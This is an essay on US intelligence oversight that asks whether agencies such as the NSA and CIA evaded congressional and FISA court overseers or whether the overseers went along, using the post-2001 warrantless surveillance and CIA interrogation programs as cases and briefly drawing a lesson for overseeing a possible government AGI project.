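# Did US intelligence agencies escape oversight, or did their overseers go along? The record and its lesson for a government AGI project

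## The two explanations and the bodies that oversee US intelligence

Oversight of US intelligence means checking whether the country's spy agencies act legally, whether their work is effective and what it costs. Congress does most of this through committees. A special court rules on some kinds of surveillance, and inspectors general, officials who investigate their own agencies, report to the agency's head and to Congress. The best-known agencies are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits spies and runs secret operations abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a briefing paper for legislators, counted seventeen intelligence bodies in 2018. Nearly everything they do is secret. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019)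 points out that the press and private watchdog groups cannot scrutinize spy agencies as they can the Department of Energy. If the official overseers miss something or let it pass, there may be nobody else able to catch it.

Since the 1970s, Americans have repeatedly learned, years late, of secret programs that many of them thought illegal or wrong. Each time, people ask how the overseers let it happen, and they give two answers.

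One explanation is evasion, in which an agency uses silence, falsehood, delay or disobedience to keep an overseer from knowing about its activities or making decisions about them. This became the usual account after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critics of the Bush administration said officials had withheld information from Congress about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's harsh interrogations and secret prisons. The account is plausible on its face because agencies hold the secrets and write the briefings, and a legislator who has never heard of a program cannot ask about it.

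The other explanation is acquiescence, in which an overseer who knows enough to object and has the power to act approves or does nothing. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart accepted that officials had kept secrets from Congress but argued that this was "not the entire story". Nearly all of the more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff she interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She put much of the blame on Congress. Voters care little about intelligence, so legislators gain little by mastering it, and only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart conceded that hearings are a crude measure because much oversight happens by telephone.

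Both explanations can be true of the same agency. A Cato Institute text on the CIA's refusal to cooperate with congressional inquiries also calls the intelligence committees "too easily co-opted". That second criticism is a charge of capture, in which an overseer comes to share or serve the interests of the body it oversees. A legislator may also go along without being captured, because she is busy or thinks the program is a good idea.

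Which explanation is right matters because each calls for a different remedy. If agencies hid programs from people who would have stopped them, the remedy is more disclosure, such as wider briefings or auditors who can read the files themselves. If the overseers knew and went along, more briefings won't fix the problem. The remedy is then to change who the overseers are, or what they stand to gain or lose by objecting. The same question would arise if the US government ever ran a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and put an intelligence or defense agency in charge. Whoever designed the project's controls would probably start from the existing oversight system, and would need to know how it had failed.

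### From a few senior members to permanent committees

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it set up no new body to oversee the agency. The job fell by default to the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, according to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008. Each committee handled the agency through an informal subcommittee of a few trusted members, and a chamber's two subcommittees often had the same members. Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat, led the Senate Armed Services Committee for most of the years from 1951 to 1969 and sat on Appropriations the whole time. His committee's CIA subcommittee met once in 1951. The subcommittees typically kept no transcripts, and they returned secret papers to the CIA because they had nowhere to store them. The most sensitive matters came up only in private talks between the CIA's director and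 a chairman, sometimes over breakfast.

Much of the surviving evidence suggests that these men did not want to hear about the agency's work, rather than that the agency hid it from them. Walter Pforzheimer, then the CIA's legislative counsel, later said that the main problem was that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen". He was not a neutral witness, but senators said similar things in public. Mike Mansfield of Montana had been proposing a joint committee of both chambers since 1953, and his third version, which gave the committee its own professional staff, reached the Senate floor in April 1956. During the debate he asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the CIA had refused to answer questions. Saltonstall replied that the senators were the reluctant ones. By asking, he said, "we might obtain information which I personally would rather not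 have", unless his duties made it essential. But Russell told the Senate that the CIA had answered every question, including some about activities "which it almost chills the marrow of a man to hear about". The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal, 59 to 27.

But the CIA tried to influence that vote. Allen Dulles, its director, supplied friendly senators with talking points and urged Russell to hold a subcommittee meeting as "a good psychological move". President Eisenhower also lobbied against the proposal. Helping to defeat a stricter overseer lets an agency choose who oversees it, though it isn't the same as hiding a program from an overseer. Snider concludes that the subcommittees never probed what the CIA was doing and "simply didn't know". That can't be entirely true of the money, since the same members funded an enormous expansion of secret operations between 1948 and 1953, and Snider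 thinks they must have understood in general terms what they were funding.

The arrangement began to break down in 1974. Newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and Congress was angry that nobody had told it about CIA operations in Chile and Southeast Asia. It passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred spending on covert action unless the president issued a "finding" to Congress explaining why the operation mattered to national security. (Covert action means trying to influence events abroad without acknowledging the US role, as distinct from collecting intelligence.) Two temporary committees, under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, then investigated the agencies, and their work helped lead to permanent committees.

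The Senate created the first of the two intelligence committees, the Select Committee on Intelligence, in May 1976, by 72 votes to 22. The House created the second, the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, in July 1977, by 227 to 171. Their designers had learned from the Russell years. The new committees had their own staff, about fifty people in the Senate within two years, and the Senate barred its chairman from leading another major committee at the same time. Senators could serve for eight years and representatives for six, so that they would leave before the agencies could win them over. But the limits also made members easier to confuse, because they had less time to gain expertise. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, told Zegart that learning the basics usually took half of a member's term. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004.

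To oversee electronic surveillance inside the United States, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, usually called the FISA court. Its judges rule in secret on government surveillance requests, and their decisions can be appealed to the Court of Review. Congress added the last main part of the oversight system in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, when it gave the CIA an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had decided that the agency had little inclination to police itself.

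### What the overseers can demand, and what they can do

President Carter ordered the agencies in 1978 to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress wrote the phrase into law in 1980. It is now in section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The president must ensure that the committees are told about intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not begun, and must promptly report any illegal activity. Under section 3092, agency heads must also give either committee the material it requests, including the legal basis for their activities.

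The duties in section 3092 apply only so far as they are consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", which gives agencies room to withhold information. But under section 3091, no agency may refuse the committees on the ground that telling them would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. For covert action, a further exception lets a president limit notice to a handful of congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Congress has tightened the rules for the most closely held projects, known as controlled access programs. An agency head must notify congressional leaders and the intelligence and appropriations committees before setting one up. Programs that began after late December 2024 may not receive money from the national intelligence budget until that notice arrives.

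The intelligence committees may know about an activity, but they have only indirect powers to stop it. Section 3091 expressly says that an agency does not need their approval to begin. Their strongest power is over money. Under section 3094 of the U.S. Code, an agency may spend appropriated funds on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized them for it, and may spend nothing on an activity for which Congress denied funds. The CIA can get around the authorization requirement by using its contingency reserve, and agencies can do so by moving money to a more urgent activity. Either step requires notice to Congress but no new vote. Snider adds that the CIA often paid for overseas operations out of supplemental spending bills, on which the intelligence committees never formally acted.

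The committees can also hold hearings, write legislation and subpoena witnesses and documents. The Senate committee can also vote to publish a secret, under rules set out in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. The president then has five days to object in writing. If he does, the committee or the two party leaders can take the question to the full Senate, which debates it behind closed doors and votes. The CIA and the White House disliked this power from the start. According to The Cipher Brief, senators wanted to avoid an immediate constitutional fight over it, so they set up the committee by a Senate resolution, which lacks the force of law.

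Snider judges that most administrations back off from a covert action if a committee still opposes it once the arguments are over. He says this has not happened very often, but often enough for presidents to take the committees seriously. The FISA court has a more direct power, since it can refuse an order that the government needs. An inspector general can investigate and report, but must leave any action to others.

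### Four questions that tell the failures apart

Four questions, asked in order about a single overseer and a single program, distinguish one kind of failure from another. Was the overseer told? Was the account accurate and complete? Could the overseer act on it? Did the overseer act?

| Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | Evasion |
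| Yes | No | – | – | Evasion |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | Knew but was powerless |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No, or gave approval | Acquiescence |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agency disobeyed | Evasion |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the agency complied | Oversight worked |

An overseer who knew but was powerless needs neither more disclosure nor a replacement. She needs a vote, a staff or permission to speak.

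Saltonstall's case counts as acquiescence. He did not know the details, but only because he preferred not to ask, and he knew enough to ask and had the standing to insist on an answer. An agency whose own lawyers misunderstand its computers may give a false account in good faith. This still counts as evasion, because the overseer is as uninformed as if the agency had lied, but the agency is less to blame and the remedy may be better engineering. Acquiescence does not prove that anyone did wrong. A committee may hear everything, consider it and approve a program because it is lawful and useful. The label means only that the overseer shared in the agency's decision.

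In a hypothetical case, an agency secretly copies the passenger lists of every bus company in the country. In March its director tells the Senate committee that the agency "obtains some travel records on foreign suspects". This is evasion, because the account leaves out millions of ordinary Americans. In September the director describes the whole program to all fifteen members and gives them the legal opinion. They could call a hearing or cut the program's money from the next authorization bill, but they renew the funding without a question. From then on it is acquiescence, and further briefing would not have helped. If the director had instead told only the chairman in September, on condition that he tell nobody else, it would have been neither evasion nor acquiescence, because the chairman would have known about the program but been powerless to vote down a budget alone.

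### What the surviving evidence leaves out

Outsiders can examine only the cases that leaked or that the government declassified, and these are not a fair sample. The record understates evasion because it omits any program that an agency has hidden completely. It also understates successful oversight, because a committee that quietly blocks a proposal seldom causes a scandal and often leaves no public document. Officials drop some proposals even earlier because they imagine having to explain them at a hearing. Zegart notes that this kind of oversight can be potent, even though "it looks like no oversight at all" from outside.

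Even the best histories share the problem. Snider had access to secret CIA files, but where he could, he chose episodes that were already partly public, because the odds of declassifying anything else were "practically nil". He did not ask for the intelligence committees' own records because the committees had been reluctant to open them to outsiders. He found little on paper from before the mid-1970s, because directors often spoke to members of Congress with no one there to take notes.

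Counting known cases therefore cannot show which failure is more common, but the documents can sometimes show that a particular overseer knew of a program by a certain date, and what he or she did next. Even then they need careful reading, because an agency facing criticism has good reason to release proof that it briefed Congress, and a legislator in the same position has good reason to remember the briefing as vague. Where their accounts differ, a note written at the time is better evidence than either side's memory.

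## Briefings limited to a few congressional leaders: warrantless surveillance after 2001

A president who does not want to tell both intelligence committees about a covert action can tell eight members of Congress instead. This group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two party leaders in the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration briefed an even smaller group about a surveillance program that was not a covert action. Officials later said that these members had gone along with the program, but several of the members denied it.

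### How a restricted briefing works

Congress created the procedure in 1980, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter had not told the committees beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The rule is now in 50 U.S.C. § 3093(c)(2), *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

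The president must sign a finding for any covert action. He alone decides whether "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential to limit who sees it, and the statute does not define that phrase. Before the operation starts, he reports the finding to the eight, who cannot veto it. He also gives the two committee chairs a signed copy and states in writing why he is leaving everyone else out. Under amendments passed in 2010, he must tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, he must either show those members the finding or give the eight fresh reasons for withholding it.

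The leaders who are briefed can also do little with what they hear. In a letter to President Bush, Harman (2006), then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained that members could not take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with colleagues on their own committee. None of these limits is in the statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* calls the ban on telling colleagues more a convention than a binding rule. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide for themselves when to inform the full committees, and each committee to write procedures for doing so. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Members who had attended the briefings said the executive branch set the terms.

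A looser custom, the Gang of Four briefing, covers secret activities other than covert action, chiefly programs that collect intelligence. The executive branch tells only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, usually by word of mouth. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* traces the custom to before the committees existed and finds no basis for it in statute or committee rules, so it requires neither written reasons nor a 180-day review. Committee leaders have generally accepted it, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) still described it as current practice. Bayh and Barry Goldwater, the Senate committee's senior Republican in the late 1970s, kept some of these briefings to themselves and passed others on to the whole committee. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee late in the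 Bush years, said he could not bring a lawyer or a technical expert into the room.

### What the program collected, and who knew

The surveillance program was code-named Stellar Wind. Its main public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the inspectors general of five agencies wrote after interviewing about 200 people. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the White House asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether his agency could do more against terrorism. He replied that it could not under its existing authority. When officials asked what he might do with more authority, he put together what was useful and technically possible, which became the basis of the program. Bush authorized it in October 2001 and renewed it about every 45 days. It ended in January 2007.

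The NSA intercepted the content of calls and messages into and out of the United States when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It did so without the FISA court orders that the 1978 surveillance law required. Bush acknowledged this part of the program after *The New York Times* exposed it in December 2005, but the government kept other parts secret for longer, including the collection of metadata (records of who contacted whom and when). The classified version of the Offices of Inspectors General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the government later released in part, describes the metadata collection.

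White House officials and Hayden gave the first congressional briefing on October 25, 2001, to Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss of the House committee and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby of the Senate committee. By the NSA's count, Hayden and his successor gave about 49 briefings to members and their staff up to January 2007, only 17 of them before the program was exposed. The first briefing for all eight leaders was on March 10, 2004, according to emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), a blog post that compares the government's list of briefings with members' own accounts. On the day Bush confirmed the program's existence, Harman asked Hayden to brief her whole committee. Hayden agreed, but the White House canceled the briefing and didn't brief the other members for months.

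The FISA court was even less well informed. Until January 2006 only its presiding judge was "read in", meaning approved for access to the secret and briefed on it, usually with a signed nondisclosure agreement. The first was Royce Lamberth, in January 2002, followed by his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. The court needed to know about the warrantless program because information from it could affect the government's applications for ordinary warrants. The inspectors general concluded that the initial delay had needlessly jeopardized the Justice Department's relationship with the court, and that reading in only one judge had unbalanced the judges' workload. The government was not asking Lamberth to approve the program, which at that stage ran on the president's authority alone.

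### Were the members told the truth?

In an account that emptywheel reproduces, Harman described her first briefing, on January 29, 2003. Officials told her that the NSA was tracking al-Qaeda's communications through access points inside the United States, and that the terrorists would stop using those channels if they found out. The officials also assured her that the program was legal and that the most senior people at the Justice Department gave it a full legal review every 45 to 60 days.

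If she remembered this correctly, the last assurance was badly misleading. The inspectors general found that until May 2003 a single lawyer, John Yoo, had done the Justice Department's legal analysis of the program. His supervisor did not know about the program, and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, had approved the first authorization on the same day he learned of it. Yoo's opinions did not mention that the 1978 law allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had meant the law to apply in wartime. They also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. The inspectors general concluded that the White House had told so few people about the program that the Justice Department could not adequately review its legality in its earliest phase. Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel at the time, told the inspectors general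 that the attorney general's signature would also have value "prospectively" if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program.

Harman published her account in 2008, when she had good reason to stress how little she had known, and there is no public transcript of the briefing to check it against. She also supported the program. When Fox News asked why she had not objected at the time, she said she "came into an ongoing process" and had believed the legal framework was settled. On the day of Bush's announcement, a former CIA general counsel told her that the program had bypassed the 1978 law. She could have learned this in 2003 by asking the briefers whether they had court orders.

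### The dispute over who should have been briefed

In a letter of January 4, 2006, Harman argued that the restricted briefings were illegal. The Gang of Eight rule applies only to covert action, which the statute defines to exclude activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Two weeks later a specialist at the Congressional Research Service reached much the same view, more cautiously. Cumming (2006), in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*, wrote that if the NSA program was a collection program, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". For such programs the statute requires the president to inform "the congressional intelligence committees" and does not provide for informing a smaller group instead.

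The administration could point to the "due regard" exception for sensitive sources and methods. Cumming thought it might argue that discussing the program at all would expose how it worked, and that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings for years. But he noted that when Congress wrote the exception in 1980, it expected agencies to hold back "certain sensitive aspects" of a program in extremely rare circumstances, and did not expressly recognize a right to hide a program's existence.

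Bush answered publicly that his officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. In a letter for the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2006), its Republican chairman, Peter Hoekstra, gave a fuller legal defense and called Cumming's memo flawed and incomplete. He wrote that the law lets the president and the committees agree on their own reporting procedures, and that the briefings had followed the practices they had developed. He added that the law's text does not require officials to brief each member, and that chairmen customarily receive many reports on behalf of their committees.

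Hoekstra was right that the text does not mention individual members. His comparison with ordinary reports is weaker, because a chairman can hardly receive information on his committee's behalf if he may not share it with them. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, later sided with Harman on the main point. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he told the Senate committee that the program had not been a covert action, so the Gang of Eight limits should not have applied. In 2006 the head of one overseeing committee was defending an arrangement that had kept most of his own members uninformed, and that is what matters in judging whether the agencies evaded oversight or their overseers went along.

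### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Cheney, Hayden and the director of the CIA briefed the four committee leaders. Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote Cheney a letter by hand the same day, which emptywheel transcribes. He said the activities raised "profound oversight issues". Because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The meeting had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project under John Poindexter, and made him more worried about where the administration was heading on surveillance. He wrote that he could not satisfy his "lingering concerns" without more information and independent legal or technical advice.

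Rockefeller ended his letter by telling Cheney that he was keeping a copy in a sealed envelope in the Senate committee's secure rooms, "to ensure that I have a record of this communication". Members briefed on the program could not take notes or tell colleagues, so they had few other ways to prove later what they had thought. In a passage of his book *State of War* quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, James Risen, one of the reporters who exposed the program, wrote that he found no evidence that Cheney replied.

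After Bush acknowledged the program, Rockefeller released the letter, and Republicans disputed what it proved. Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's chairman, said he was "puzzled" by it, and the Washington Times (2005) reported that he scathingly rejected Rockefeller's claim that the briefings had deeply concerned him. Cheney later called it "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller wrote it to protect himself. In the same interview (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*), he claimed that Rockefeller had lost his copy and had to ask the vice president's office for another, but NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* reported that Rockefeller retrieved it from the committee's secure space.

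Rockefeller may well have written the letter partly to protect himself, but it still shows what he told the White House in 2003. Cheney also said that at the meetings on the program "everybody in the room signed up to it". Whatever Rockefeller said aloud, he declined in his letter that day to endorse the program. However, he did not demand a legal opinion, propose a date for a fuller briefing or ask Cheney to stop the program. Hayden could therefore tell the inspectors general, without contradicting the letter, that no member of Congress had ever suggested that the NSA should stop.

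### The meeting of March 10, 2004

In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that parts of the program were legal. Bush told Cheney to call in the eight congressional leaders, who all met Cheney, Gonzales, Hayden and other officials in the White House Situation Room that afternoon. Nobody invited the Justice Department, whose lawyers could have explained their objections.

Gonzales's notes record that individual leaders expressed "thoughts and concerns", and he told the inspectors general that the leaders' consensus was to continue. He had said the same to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007, adding "at least for now". Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader, then issued statements denying any consensus. Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The inspectors general did not interview any of the eight about the meeting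 because they considered doing so beyond the scope of their review.

Gonzales's notes deserve some weight as a written record, but he was not neutral, since the White House badly wanted support that day. The most useful evidence comes from Pelosi's spokesman, whom emptywheel quotes from a *New York Times* report. He said Pelosi did not dispute that most of those present had favored continuing the program, but that she had dissented and supported the Justice Department's objections. Most likely, then, a majority agreed, at least one member did not, and Gonzales exaggerated when he called this a consensus. It also follows that the objections came up at the meeting, so the leaders knew from that afternoon that the government's own lawyers doubted the program was legal.

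### Does being briefed amount to consent?

In January 2006 Bush said that the members his officials had briefed had been free to express approval or disapproval. Rockefeller had already said, in a statement that Progress Pond reposted, that the administration never gave them the chance to do either. The law supports Rockefeller's view. An intelligence activity can begin without Congress's approval, so a briefing only gives members notice, and staying silent in one is not a vote in favor. An administration that relies on this rule to act without asking Congress cannot fairly treat silence as approval.

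The four or eight members who were briefed also could not consent on behalf of committees that did not know there was anything to approve. Even Harman's support covered only the program as officials had described it to her. She learned that the program bypassed the 1978 law only after the newspaper exposed it, and by 2008 she still had not seen the main legal opinions.

The March 2004 meeting was different because the White House did ask. Members who said yes, knowing that the Justice Department had objected, came much closer to consenting. They had not heard from the lawyers who objected, but they could have refused to answer until they had.

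### What the members could have done

Defenders of restricted briefings reply that the members who were briefed chose to stay silent. Hoekstra called it "nuts" for members to say they could do nothing, and the Congressional Research Service cites his claim that he once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. But Hoekstra was a Republican chairman complaining to a Republican president. Rockefeller complained from the minority and apparently received no answer. Pelosi objected in person, and Bush continued the program.

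Members could also have tried to cut off the program's money, but that takes a majority, and the four leaders could not have persuaded a majority without revealing what the vote was about. The day after Rockefeller wrote his letter, the Senate voted unanimously to block money for Total Information Awareness, a project his briefing had reminded him of. Senators knew about that project and could debate it, whereas only a few of them had heard of Stellar Wind.

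Members have a more drastic option under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which bars anyone outside Congress from holding them to account for what they say in either chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected him. None of the leaders described Stellar Wind on the floor, though any of them could have done so without fear of prosecution for the speech.

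Their failure to use this power is weak evidence that they approved of the program. The clause does not protect members from punishment or expulsion by their own chamber, or from voters. Members also could not control who would learn what they disclosed in a speech. Officials had told Harman that exposure would lead al-Qaeda to abandon the channels that the NSA was watching. A member who could not ask a lawyer whether the program was illegal would have had to risk that outcome on suspicion alone.

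The leaders also had options that did not require going public, and their failure to use them is harder to excuse. No statute stopped them from telling their own committees behind closed doors, as Bayh and Goldwater had sometimes done. The committees could then have demanded the legal opinions, held closed hearings or tried to restrict the program's money in the classified part of a spending bill. A senator with one colleague's support can also move the whole Senate into secret session. The leaders would have had to defy the White House, which might have stopped briefing them. Bendix and Quirk conclude in *Secrecy and negligence* that briefing a few leaders produced no effective legislative control, and they blame neglect by Congress as well as secrecy in the executive branch.

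### Applying the four questions

The answers depend on which overseer one asks about, and for the leaders they change in March 2004.

| Overseer | Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other intelligence committee members, before the exposure | No | – | – | – | Evasion |
| Committee leaders, October 2001 to March 2004 | Yes | No, if Harman's account is right | – | – | Evasion |
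| Leaders who favored continuing in March 2004 | Yes | Incomplete, but they knew of the legal objection | Yes, together | Gave approval | Mostly acquiescence |
| Leaders who objected in March 2004 | Yes | Incomplete, but they knew of the legal objection | Only by breaking the secrecy custom | Objected, but did not tell their committees | Close to powerless |
| FISA court's presiding judges, at first | Yes | Unclear from the unclassified report | No, with no request to rule on | – | Knew but was powerless |
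| FISA court's other judges, before January 2006 | No | – | – | – | Evasion |

The third row is the least certain. Harman said that nobody had told the Gang of Eight that the program violated the 1978 law, and the White House gave the leaders a one-sided account. On a strict reading of the second question, this would also count as evasion. But acquiescence requires only that overseers know enough to object, and the leaders did once they heard that the Justice Department would not certify the program. None of the eight took it to a full committee in the 21 months before a newspaper exposed it.

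## Briefings that were incomplete or false: CIA detention and interrogation

After September 11, the CIA captured suspected members of al-Qaeda, held them in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them brutally. The program ran from 2002 to 2009. Unlike Stellar Wind, it was a covert action, so the law allowed the president to limit notice to the Gang of Eight. The CIA told the leaders of both intelligence committees about its methods within weeks of first using them. But much of what the CIA told them was incomplete or false, so they did not learn what the program was like.

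### The first briefings

On September 17, 2001, President Bush signed an order letting the CIA capture and detain people who posed a serious threat. The order did not mention interrogation. On August 1, 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved ten harsh techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner the CIA believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound man's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA used the techniques that month. It briefed the House committee's leaders, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, on September 4, and the Senate committee's leaders, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on September 27.

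Graham asked for more information. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the CIA did not respond, and its officials noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) describes an email in which the CIA's liaison to Congress hoped to get "off the hook on the cheap".

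Graham had also proposed in November 2002 that the committee make its own assessment of the interrogations. The CIA waited out his chairmanship, and his successor, Pat Roberts, heard about the proposal at a CIA briefing on February 4, 2003. emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010) quotes the CIA's memo of the meeting, in which Stan Moskowitz, the agency's head of congressional affairs, describes explaining Graham's request. According to the memo, the CIA discouraged the idea and Roberts dropped it at once. The CIA had an interest in showing that Roberts agreed, but no committee review followed, and as chairman he could have insisted on one.

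### What did Pelosi know?

The September 4 briefing became a public dispute in 2009, when Pelosi was Speaker of the House. Intelligence officials gave Congress a list of briefings, and the entry for that day indicated that the CIA had described the techniques already used on Abu Zubaydah. Pelosi replied that the briefers had told her they were not using waterboarding, and she accused the CIA of misleading Congress. Interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times the month before the briefing. Goss, who had also attended and later ran the CIA, wrote in *The Washington Post* that the members had understood what the agency was doing.

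Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said that records from 2002 showed CIA officers had briefed truthfully. He had also warned Congress that the CIA's list of briefings relied on officers' notes and recollections and might not be accurate. The list was wrong about Graham. The CIA said it had briefed him on four dates, but he found from his detailed daily diary that three were mistaken, and the CIA conceded this. In an interview, Truthout's *Sen. Graham*, he answered "Frankly, no" when asked whether the CIA had told him the truth about interrogation while he was chairman.

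No published transcript settles what Pelosi heard in September 2002, but she said an aide told her in February 2003 that the CIA had since informed other members about the waterboarding. So by her own account, she knew about it more than three years before Bush acknowledged that the program existed. By February 2003 she was the House minority leader and no longer on the committee. She could not have stopped the program from the minority, but she also left it to her successor on the committee, Jane Harman, to object, saying that Harman was the proper person to do so.

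### Harman's letter and the destroyed tapes

Harman did protest. On February 10, 2003, less than two weeks after her first briefing on Stellar Wind, she wrote to the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, asking whether the president had approved the techniques and whether the White House had considered them as a matter of policy as well as law. The CIA had told her that it had videotapes of Abu Zubaydah and planned to destroy them once its inspector general finished an inquiry. She urged the agency to reconsider, because the tapes would be the best proof that the written record was accurate and destroying them would reflect badly on it. Muller replied eighteen days later that she could assume the executive branch had dealt with the policy questions, but he did not mention the tapes.

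In November 2005 the head of the CIA's clandestine service, Jose Rodriguez, had 92 tapes destroyed, against Harman's advice. Rockefeller wrote in *Additional Views*, a set of senators' statements published with the committee's study, that the CIA acted against the explicit direction of the White House and the director of national intelligence. Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* describes both as objecting beforehand. A federal prosecutor later investigated the destruction and brought no charges.

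Harman's case is unusual because the CIA told her accurately what it intended to do and she objected in writing, though her objection made no difference. But when the public learned of the destruction in December 2007, the Senate committee began to investigate, and its staff read the cables that interrogators had sent to headquarters about Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner. That inquiry led to the committee's full study.

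### Four years until the full committee heard

Rockefeller had the same trouble with this program as with Stellar Wind. He wrote that the CIA rejected his follow-up questions, sometimes barred him from consulting his own counsel, and blocked his attempt to start an investigation. He came to see the briefings as a "box checking exercise" that would let the administration say it had informed Congress. In 2005 the agency refused his request for more than a hundred documents cited by its inspector general.

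*Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), the reply of the committee's Republicans, disputes that last point. It quotes a January 2006 letter in which an aide to the director of national intelligence refused to give the full committee access to the papers but offered them to its leaders and staff directors. Rockefeller could therefore have read them, but he could not have shown them to the other senators whose votes he needed to order an investigation.

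The CIA first briefed the full Senate committee on September 6, 2006, the day Bush told the public about the program. By then the CIA had already taken custody of 117 of its 119 known prisoners. Until that day, the agency had declined to answer other members' questions about interrogation, although its officials had been talking to journalists. In 2005 the deputy head of its Counterterrorism Center explained the reason for talking to the press to a colleague, writing, "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered". The officer wrote that Congress would read the press coverage and cut the CIA's authorities and budget. At least one senior official therefore expected Congress to leave the program alone if it was badly informed, but thought it might intervene if it became hostile.

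The White House decided who could be briefed, but the CIA was responsible for telling those people the truth. Roll Call's *CIA Report Leaves Open Questions About White House Knowledge* (2014) reported that the CIA told the committee that briefings took place "for those the White House determined had a need to know".

### What six million pages showed

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole program. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it leased rather than at the Senate. According to the foreword by the committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, the staff had read more than six million pages there by late 2012, including cables, emails, briefing papers and interview transcripts. The finished study is more than 6,700 pages long and classified. The committee released a summary of about 500 pages on December 9, 2014, and Feinstein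 introduced it on the Senate floor in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014).

The committee concluded that the interrogations were far worse than the CIA had told anyone outside the agency. Interrogators kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in painful positions. CIA records did not support the agency's claim that it began with an open, non-threatening approach. The CIA also gave inaccurate information when it briefed the committee's leaders before September 2006 and the full committee afterward. After several senators criticized the program in letters to CIA Director Michael Hayden, he told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program".

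The CIA also misinformed the Justice Department about how it applied the techniques, how they physically affected prisoners and how well they worked. The department's lawyers had approved the techniques partly because the CIA said its interrogators were certain that Abu Zubaydah was withholding plans for attacks, a claim the lawyers did not check. The lawyers warned that their conclusions might not hold if the facts changed, but the CIA rarely told them when it found that it had given them wrong information.

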